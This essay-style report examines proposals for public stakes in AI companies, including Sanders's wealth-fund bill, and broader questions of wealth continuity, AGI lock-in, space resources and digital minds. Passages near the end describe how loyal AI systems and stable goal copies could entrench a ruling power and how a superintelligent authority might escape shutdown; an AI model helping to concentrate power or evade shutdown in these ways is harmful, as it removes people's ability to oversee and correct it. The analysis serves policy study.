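*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Trump had already promised to meet AI companies about a "partnership" that would give Americans equity. In October, Trump told *TIME* that he might take a stake. In late November, he said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the chip maker Nvidia. Mint's report then still described the 5% idea only as something Altman had discussed.

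Bernie Sanders's bill is much more detailed. His Senate office announced it on 18 June in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics would have to give the fund half of its equity within 90 days. A company with 100 shares could do this by issuing another 100 to the fund, which would halve existing shareholders' stakes. Companies like Google would first have to split off their AI business, and the fund would take half of that business only.

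A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list that Congress supplied, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, the fund would pay out 5% of its average market value each year for direct payments and services such as health care and housing. The bill forbids using the money to bail out AI companies.

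Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterm elections, which improved the bill's chances only a little. It expires with the old Congress in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports that Sanders plans several AI bills for 2027 and wants a ban on developing superintelligence, but does not mention the wealth fund.

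### What each American would receive

When the 5% idea surfaced in July, OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first aiming for $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic's value is less certain because it was still preparing to go public. Income Magazine's *OpenAI a atras o finanţare de 11 miliarde de dolari*, citing Reuters, gives about $1.5 trillion, while Sostav's *OpenAI привлекла первые $11 млрд*, citing Bloomberg, gives $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. The table uses $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and divides each holding among 340 million people.

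| Public holding | Total value | Value per person | 4% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and of Anthropic | $137.5 billion | $404 | $16 | $20 |
| Sanders's fund, by his estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $824 | $1,029 |

The two companies together are worth less than $3 trillion, so a 50% stake in each would provide only about a fifth of Sanders's $7 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from chip makers, data centres and the AI businesses of large technology companies. Nobody knows what those businesses would be worth after a forced separation.

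Even $7 trillion is small next to the possible loss of wages. Paying out 5% would provide $350 billion a year, less than a tenth of the money needed to replace half of what American workers would lose if labour's share halved. To pay everyone $12,000 a year, the fund would need about $82 trillion, so the companies would have to be worth $163 trillion, nearly twelve times as much as Sanders's estimate implies. With 5% stakes, they would have to be worth more than $1,600 trillion.

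Such growth is conceivable if machines come to do nearly all work, which is also when people would most need the money. A stake acquired now is best seen as a claim on that future wealth. A 5% stake would not noticeably raise anyone's income until then.

### Cash or control

Cameron argues that Sanders's fund could not both pay a large dividend and keep its votes. Technology companies reinvest most of their profits, and their dividends are typically about a tenth of the 5% the fund would pay out. The fund would have to sell shares to raise the rest, and each sale would reduce its votes.

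The conflict is real but would develop slowly. If dividends supplied 0.5% of the fund's value each year, the fund would have to sell 4.5% of its shares annually to pay out 5%. Its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 32% after ten years and 25% after fifteen, still enough to make it the largest shareholder in most companies. The fund could grow in value while its stake shrank if share prices rose by more than 4.5% a year. A commission with half the votes could reduce the need for sales by demanding higher dividends, but the companies would have less to invest.

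Cameron also doubts that the shares would keep their value. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and investors would pay less for a company whose largest owner had that aim. If prices fell by 40% when the bill passed, the fund would start with $4.2 trillion and pay each American about $620 a year.

### Stakes the government already holds

The federal government became a large shareholder without passing a law to create a fund. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute. In late October, a Mint report listed 43 deals worth about $30 billion in total, some of which give the government only an option to take shares later. The deals include 14 in chips, at least 16 in metals and other materials, and stakes in nine quantum computing companies. The government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it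 veto some company decisions.

The government's stake in Intel has been by far its most profitable. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the chip maker for $8.9 billion, mostly grants that it had already promised the company. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The stake was worth $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion by late October 2026. The paper gain of $32 billion comes to about $94 for each American, down from $153 a few weeks earlier, though nobody has received any of it.

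The Intel stake shows that a government can make money this way, but the choice of company looks arbitrary. Trump announced the deal days after demanding that Intel's chief executive resign. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research group, told Mint that Washington has many dealmakers "and no chief investment officer" for its holdings. Norway, by contrast, has published rules on what its fund may buy and how much.

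### A regulator with shares to protect

DeHaven says that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them, and investigates them. If it also owned them, it could favour their products over a rival's or investigate them less strictly. Under Sanders's fund, a safety rule that reduced the value of AI companies by 10% would cost every American about $100 a year. Voters who relied on the fund's payments might oppose the rule. Zuckerman suspects that some AI companies want a public fund because it would protect them from regulation and competition.

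Norway has met a mild form of this problem, even though its fund holds tiny stakes and has strong institutions behind it. The fund excludes companies for ethical reasons, such as serious human rights violations. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, because the returns had become too important to risk. Ministers had warned that the fund might have to sell its largest technology holdings.

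Sanders would reply that his commission would not act like an ordinary investor. The bill would require it to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as sound finances. But the president would nominate its members, and in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several supposedly independent commissions while lawsuits over the removals continued. A president who controlled the commission would have half the votes in every leading AI company. That would make it easier for one person to take command of the most powerful systems, the danger *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. Non-voting shares would avoid this danger, but the public would then lose the power Sanders wants it to have to slow development.

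The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, warns that a common owner could lead rival companies to coordinate. For this reason, US law generally forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating competition between companies, but the commission's representatives would pursue the same goals in every boardroom. Coordination on prices would hurt customers, but companies that coordinated on safety might help everyone, because each could slow down without falling behind the others.

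Trump's personal investments add to the conflict. He owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, according to financial disclosures that CBS News cites, and the White House pressed Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive in November. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

### Debt, investment and the law

Norway could save because it had surpluses. Because the United States runs large deficits, economists on the left and right expect any fund that buys shares to add to the national debt, Zuckerman reports. If the government borrowed $100 billion at 4.5% a year and the shares returned 7% a year, it would gain $2.5 billion a year. If the shares halved in value, it would lose $50 billion and still owe $100 billion. Neither Sanders's levy nor donated stakes would require borrowing, so this objection applies mainly to purchases.

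Critics quoted by The Center Square expect Sanders's levy to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters overseas if it kept its managers in the United States or most of the same shareholders, but it could not stop founders from starting their next company in another country. The threshold is also a problem, because a company would owe nothing at $199 million in AI sales but half its equity at $200 million. A levy on existing companies alone would do less to discourage new ones, as long as investors believed it would never be repeated.

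Congress can legally create a wealth fund, and a company can legally give away its shares. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but DeHaven says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. Analysts told Mint that many of the existing deals have "untested legal authority". Congress did authorise the government to invest in banks during the 2008 financial crisis. If Sanders's bill passed, shareholders would almost certainly argue in court that a compulsory transfer of half a company is a seizure of property without compensation rather than a tax. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, a levy on a particular activity, partly to survive such a challenge.

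The idea is popular, at least in outline. In a survey of 1,690 American adults by the research firm Verasight, 69% supported transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a publicly controlled fund. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) describes the proposal this way but does not quote the survey question. Support fell only to 64% when the question mentioned Sanders. But the result might be different if respondents were first told about the cost to pension savings or the risk of political control. In the same survey, only 30% trusted the US government more than leading AI developers to judge whether a model was safe.

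### The market fall of November 2026

On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5% and ended almost 12% below its October record. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that a Democratic Congress would regulate AI more strictly and delay new data centres. An index of chip makers fell over 12%. Fisher and Oliveira's *Nasdaq plunges 5.5% as AI concerns erase post-midterm gains* reports that large technology companies fell 7.3% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 4.4%.

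The table applies these falls to a $7 trillion fund that had been paying each American $1,029 a year. The last row uses the Norwegian fund's mix, which was 72.1% shares according to Habertürk's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar kaybetti* (2026). It assumes that the shares fell as much as the S&P 500 and that everything else kept its value.

| What the fund owns | Fall in one day | Loss per person | New yearly payment |
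|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chip makers | 12% | $2,500 | $906 |
| Large technology companies | 7.3% | $1,500 | $954 |
| The S&P 500 | 4.4% | $900 | $984 |
| Norway's mix | 3.2% | $650 | $997 |

A single day's fall is weak evidence, and the main indexes were still up for the year. Sanders's fund would also base its payments on an average value, which would spread out the effect of a fall, but a long slump could still reduce them. Between 2000 and 2002, the Nasdaq lost 78% and the S&P 500 lost 49%. The Nasdaq didn't recover until 2015. If falls that large lasted long enough to bring down the average, the yearly payment would shrink to $226 in a fund that followed the Nasdaq and $525 in one that followed the S&P 500.

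Diversification protects investors less than it used to, because seven technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500. Bonds don't always protect them either. In the third quarter of 2026, the Norwegian fund's bonds lost 3.5% while its shares gained 0.5%, according to AFP's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026).

There is nevertheless a good argument for a fund to hold extra AI shares, because they would work like insurance against losing one's job to AI. If AI replaces most workers, AI companies should be extremely valuable just when people need the fund's payments. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall, but people will still have their wages.

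This insurance could fail, as the events of November show. The shares fell because investors feared regulation, and no worker got a job back as a result. AI companies could also compete so hard that their customers kept most of the gains. Displaced workers would then have a fund of poor investments, while the companies that replaced them with cheap AI grew rich. A fund that owned the whole stock market, with some extra weight on AI, would cover both possibilities better than Sanders's fund or a handful of 5% stakes.

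### One fund or 340 million accounts

A government could give every citizen an investment account instead of running a single fund. Each American's share of a $7 trillion fund would be about $20,600. People can see that the account is theirs, and a legislature would find it harder to take than a dividend it sets each year, as Alaska's legislature does. Individual accounts would also avoid giving one commission half the votes in every AI company, though the firms managing the accounts would usually cast those votes unless they let the owners decide.

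People who are given shares in AI companies may sell them or entrust them to managers who misuse them. Czechoslovakia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and most people handed theirs to private investment funds. Managers of some funds stripped out the assets and left the investors with very little. Someone who sold their AI shares today to pay off a debt might have no wages and no capital twenty years later. Individual accounts also leave out people born after the government hands out the shares, while a permanent fund can pay each new generation.

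The children's accounts in the 2025 tax law show how private contributions can widen the wealth gap. Families can add up to $5,000 a year to the government's $1,000 deposit. At a 7% return, the deposit alone would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child is 18, but a child whose family adds the maximum every year would have about $173,000. Such accounts give everyone some capital, but they do little to limit the concentration of wealth unless the public deposit is much larger than what rich families can add.

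The economist John Roemer proposed a way to combine the two approaches in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Every adult would receive coupons to exchange for company shares. People could swap shares and keep the dividends, but they could not sell shares for cash, so nobody could spend their stake. The shares would return to the state when their owner died, and each new adult would receive a stake. People could still choose bad companies, so most would probably do best with a coupon that bought shares across the whole market.

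## When continuity conflicts with justice or with the need to adapt

Sanders's levy and Roemer's coupons would both take shares from people who own them lawfully. Anyone who values continuity has some reason to object, but that reason is weaker if the owners never had a good claim to what they hold. Britain's abolition of slavery is an extreme case, because slave owners had no good claim to the people they enslaved and the government compensated them anyway.

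### What Britain paid slave owners

On 28 August 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire, freeing more than 800,000 people. As part of the compromise that secured abolition, the government agreed to pay slave owners £20 million for the loss of their "property" (Anson and Bennett, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, 2022). This was 40% of government spending that year, according to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024). A group of financiers lent the government £15 million, and it issued the rest as public debt.

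The freed people received nothing. Children under six became free when the act took effect, but everyone older had to keep working for their former owners without pay for up to six years. Under pressure from Britain, the colonial authorities ended this "apprenticeship" early, in 1838.

The policy preserved continuity very well. Courts and contracts survived, and ranks hardly changed, because the owners swapped one asset for another. Anson and Bennett traced £3.4 million that the government paid in public debt and found that recipients had sold almost all of that debt by 1844, which gave them cash to invest elsewhere. But the policy was indefensible by almost any standard of fairness. The same £20 million would have given each freed person about £25, roughly a year's pay for an English farm labourer.

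Peaceful change is still very valuable. The United States ended slavery through a war that killed around 700,000 people. But Britain's payment to slave owners shows only that they had enough influence to demand compensation, not that they deserved it. British abolition also did not come entirely through orderly politics. Parliament acted partly because of a large uprising of enslaved people in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832, after which the authorities executed more than 300 of them.

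Defenders of continuity can reply that it is only one consideration among several. Bostrom and colleagues say their list of goals may be incomplete, and they expect a good plan to weigh other moral concerns. This answers the objection that continuity requires governments to protect unjust holdings. But the people best able to insist on continuity usually have the most to keep. Governments should therefore settle disputes over past wrongs, such as writers' claims against AI companies, before the transition makes the winners much harder to challenge.

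### Whether a poor person should want ranks preserved

Permutation loosens the link between present and future rank, so limiting it mainly helps people who are near the top now. In the earlier example, five people own 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units. The table compares three outcomes for A, the poorest, and E, the richest, if AI raises the group's total wealth from 20 units to 200. For each outcome, it gives the guaranteed amount that each person would value equally to that outcome, using the same logarithmic utility as before.

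| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to E |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone becomes ten times richer | 10 | 100 |
| A random draw decides who gets which of those fortunes | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone keeps today's wealth and shares the growth equally | 37 | 46 |

A has no reason to want the present ranks preserved for their own sake. She would prefer the random draw unless the upheaval destroyed at least two-thirds of all wealth. But both she and E would prefer the third outcome to the draw. It protects everything people own today, which takes only a tenth of the new total, and it reduces the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.04 without changing anyone's rank.

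The case for limiting concentration is therefore separate from the case for limiting permutation, and stronger. An owner who can outbid everyone else for land and political influence is dangerous, whoever that owner is. The case for limiting permutation rests partly on protecting people's plans, but those plans usually depend on how much money they have, not on how they rank against others. A retiree who was counting on $300,000 and still has it loses nothing she planned for if her neighbour becomes richer than she is.

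The other argument against permutation is that powerful people who expect to lose their place may fight to keep it. This is a reason to offer them something, as Parliament did in 1833, but how much to offer depends on the harm they could do. E could also reasonably object to the third outcome, because his share of all wealth would fall from 50% to 23% and he could buy less of anything scarce. He might accept that if the alternative were a random draw, but not if he expected to become ten times richer.

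### Changing the rules while protecting expectations

Continuity can also conflict with the need to replace institutions that no longer work. Bostrom and colleagues themselves want governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and adapt laws and norms to new circumstances. One of their examples is consent. If an AI could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, courts could no longer assume that a signed contract was fair. They might have to require that each person have a capable AI adviser.

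The US Constitution was not designed for an economy that doubles every year. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and the approval of 38 states. The states ratified the fastest one, which lowered the voting age in 1971, 100 days after Congress proposed it. If an amendment took four years, such an economy would be 16 times as large by the time the amendment passed.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six requirements, including that it be accountable and that people be able to shut it down, and finds serious failures in four. Better design might fix two of these failures, but it would not help citizens understand the authority's reasons or free them from a power they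 could never effectively contest.

Others think the economic system itself is unfit. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that companies competing for profit and speed are likely to neglect safety. They also expect rapid growth to overwhelm any environmental gains from greater efficiency, and they would cap resource use and treat AI as a commons. Their claim that AI built in a growth-oriented economy would learn to pursue endless growth is speculative. But if competition does make a catastrophe more likely, continuity is a poor reason to leave competition as it is, because a catastrophe would destroy the institutions continuity is meant to preserve.

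Governments can often change the rules without betraying people who relied on the old ones, for example by giving them notice. In 1983 Congress voted to raise the full retirement age for Social Security from 65 to 67. The first workers affected were then 45, and the full increase applied only to those born in 1960 or later. Such long notice would be useless in a fast transition. With even two years' notice, a fortune that doubled annually would grow fourfold before the new rule applied.

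Compensation works faster, but paying the full market price leaves wealth just as concentrated, because the owner holds cash instead of shares. A sliding scale, like the one Japan used for samurai stipends, can protect small savers while reducing the largest fortunes.

Governments can also remove control at once while phasing in the loss of income. Suppose a founder has 60% of the votes in a dominant AI company and a right to 20% of its profits. A new law could immediately cap anyone's votes at 10% and reduce the founder's share of profits by two percentage points a year for five years. If a court later decided that the law was unfair, the state could repay the lost income. But if the founder had kept the votes during a phase-out, the state might be unable to undo what the founder had done with them.

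Fast procedures are dangerous too, because governments tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency has passed. Rost argues that people must be able to reverse any grant of authority to an AI without needing abilities greater than their own. Bostrom and colleagues also allow for the opposite approach of slowing AI development until existing institutions can keep up. That would reduce the conflict with continuity more than any other measure, but only if rival developers slowed too.

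### How an allocation could last indefinitely

Most fortunes and governments have eventually fallen, so a bad settlement has rarely been permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI could change this. They call a feature of the world locked in when its long-run form was once uncertain but has become much more predictable. They discuss four forces that have upset political systems in the past: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion.

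Advanced AI could weaken all four. A world government would face no foreign invaders, and medicine might stop its leaders from ageing. Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose defection has brought down many regimes. A government that controlled most of the world's machines could prevent anyone else from using an invention against it.

Long lives would directly affect the distribution of wealth. If every heir splits a fortune equally between two children, each descendant has about a thousandth of it after ten generations. An owner who never died could keep all of it and never owe inheritance tax. Longevity may matter less for political power. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that, without ageing, the average dictator would rule only four years longer. Loyal machines are therefore probably a greater political danger than long lives.

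The people in charge would also need their instructions to survive. They could store many digital copies and follow the majority whenever the copies disagreed. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of containing an error at a given point, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. It is harder to keep the goals of AI systems from changing if the systems keep learning. The people in charge could restart an unchanged copy of the original system and ask it to judge any difficult case.

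Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this last step than about storing information, but they think an institution supported by most of the world's economic and military powers could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. They don't predict that this will happen. They add that lock-in could happen gradually. A government might secure its register of property for 30 years and then for 300, each time with a reasonable-sounding appeal to continuity, without anyone ever deciding to make it permanent.

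In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson doubts that one power will take over, because he thinks this would require a sudden leap in AI ability and he is sceptical of such a leap. He also says that such a power would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. The first objection is much stronger, because a billion years of rule by one power would still matter to anyone left out. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, but he is not confident that the events that would have lasting effects will happen.

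Some permanence would be welcome, since few people want the ban on slavery to expire. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For wealth, this would mean protecting basic rights and elections while leaving the distribution open to revision. It would work only if nobody became rich enough to control the elections.

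### Expiry dates and unclaimed stars

Forethought's *Better Futures* suggests explicitly temporary commitments and rules for space as ways to keep options open. An agreement on who owns AI companies could, for example, lapse after 20 years unless voters renewed it. A strong party may respect such a date. A 1903 treaty gave the United States control of the Panama Canal Zone in perpetuity, but a 1977 treaty set an end date. The United States handed over the canal in 1999, though Panama could not have forced it to. But in 2025 President Trump said he would take the canal back.

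Expiry dates don't guarantee change. Parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing some of them until 2020. Calendar dates may also come too late, because an economy that doubled every year would grow about a millionfold in 20 years. An agreement could instead expire after five years or a tenfold rise in output, whichever came first.

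Governments could also leave some resources unallocated. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that humanity could eventually reach between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> stars. Even the lower figure is about 120 million stars for every person alive. If governments reserved 99% of those stars for later generations, people alive today could still claim more than a million each.

We would lose little by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that we lose only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year. A century of deliberation would therefore lose about one part in 50 million. However, actors who expect to live for millions of years may care a great deal about distant stars and race to claim them.

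Any agreement would have to come before the first launches, because a fast spacecraft may be impossible to recall or catch. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but a 2015 American law lets US companies own what they extract there. Enforcing a reserve is also risky, because a government able to stop every unauthorised launch could keep everyone else out permanently and take the reserve for itself.

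### Digital minds as claimants

Current owners may not be the only ones with a claim to resources. Some AI systems might have moral status, meaning their interests would matter for their own sake. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, considers it reasonable to be highly uncertain whether companies will have commercial reasons to build conscious AI. If companies do build it, copying could increase the number of claimants very quickly.

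Suppose ten people live in an economy that produces 1,000 units a year. Each person needs 10 units to survive and each digital mind needs 0.08. The table compares equal shares for every mind with a rule that reserves half of all output for the ten people. Output stays at 1,000 units because land and energy are already fully in use.

| Digital minds | Equal share for each mind | Each person, with half reserved | Each digital mind, with half reserved |
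|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 990 | 1 | 50 | 0.51 |
| 9,990 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.05 |

With ten digital minds, giving everyone an equal share and reserving half for the people have the same result. With 9,990, equal shares starve the people, while reserving half for them leaves every digital mind with too little to keep running. Ten digital minds would exceed that number in ten days if every mind copied itself once a day.

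Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that copying could have this effect on a universal basic income. They also describe digital minds that might each gain far more wellbeing from a given resource than a person could. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't clearly distinguish this possibility from the claim that many digital minds could together outweigh humanity. The objection is fair, but the example depends only on the number of digital minds, since none of them has a stronger claim to resources than a person does.

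Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which people receive 0.01% of resources and digital minds receive the rest. If the economy were 10,000 times its present size, people's share would equal today's entire world output. In the small example, though, 0.01% would give each person only 0.01 units. Reserving 10% for people would work better, because each person would have exactly 10 units and each of the 9,990 digital minds about 0.09. But with more than 11,250 digital minds, no division could keep everyone alive.

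Any lasting division of resources therefore depends on limiting copies. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who creates a new mind should first set aside enough money to support it. At a 4% return, a digital mind that needs 0.08 units a year would require an endowment of 2 units. Votes raise the same problem, since 9,990 digital minds could outvote ten people on every question, including who owns what. One solution is for a mind to share its vote equally with its copies, so that if it makes 999 copies, it and each copy have a thousandth of a vote.

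Copies might reasonably object that they did not choose how they came into existence. Shulman and Bostrom argue that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever their origin. They suggest testing a rule by asking whether people would accept it for themselves. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, they would probably limit copying and stop anyone from winning elections with clones. This is a good defence of limits on copying but a weaker defence of permanently unequal votes, because copies may develop different interests and opinions over time.

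People might also design digital minds to support human property rights. Shulman and Bostrom note that genetically engineering children this way would trouble many people, but programmers have to give an AI some preferences. They think the design might be acceptable if the minds endorsed the arrangement and it caused them no inner conflict. But the minds' consent would be weak evidence that the arrangement was fair, since their designers would have chosen it for them.

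If a government later recognised some digital minds as persons, the companies that owned them might demand compensation, as British slave owners did. Legislators could weaken that demand by announcing now that the state will not compensate owners for losing any mind that turns out to have moral status. Investors would then be warned before they bought, and any compensation could go to the minds that had done the work.
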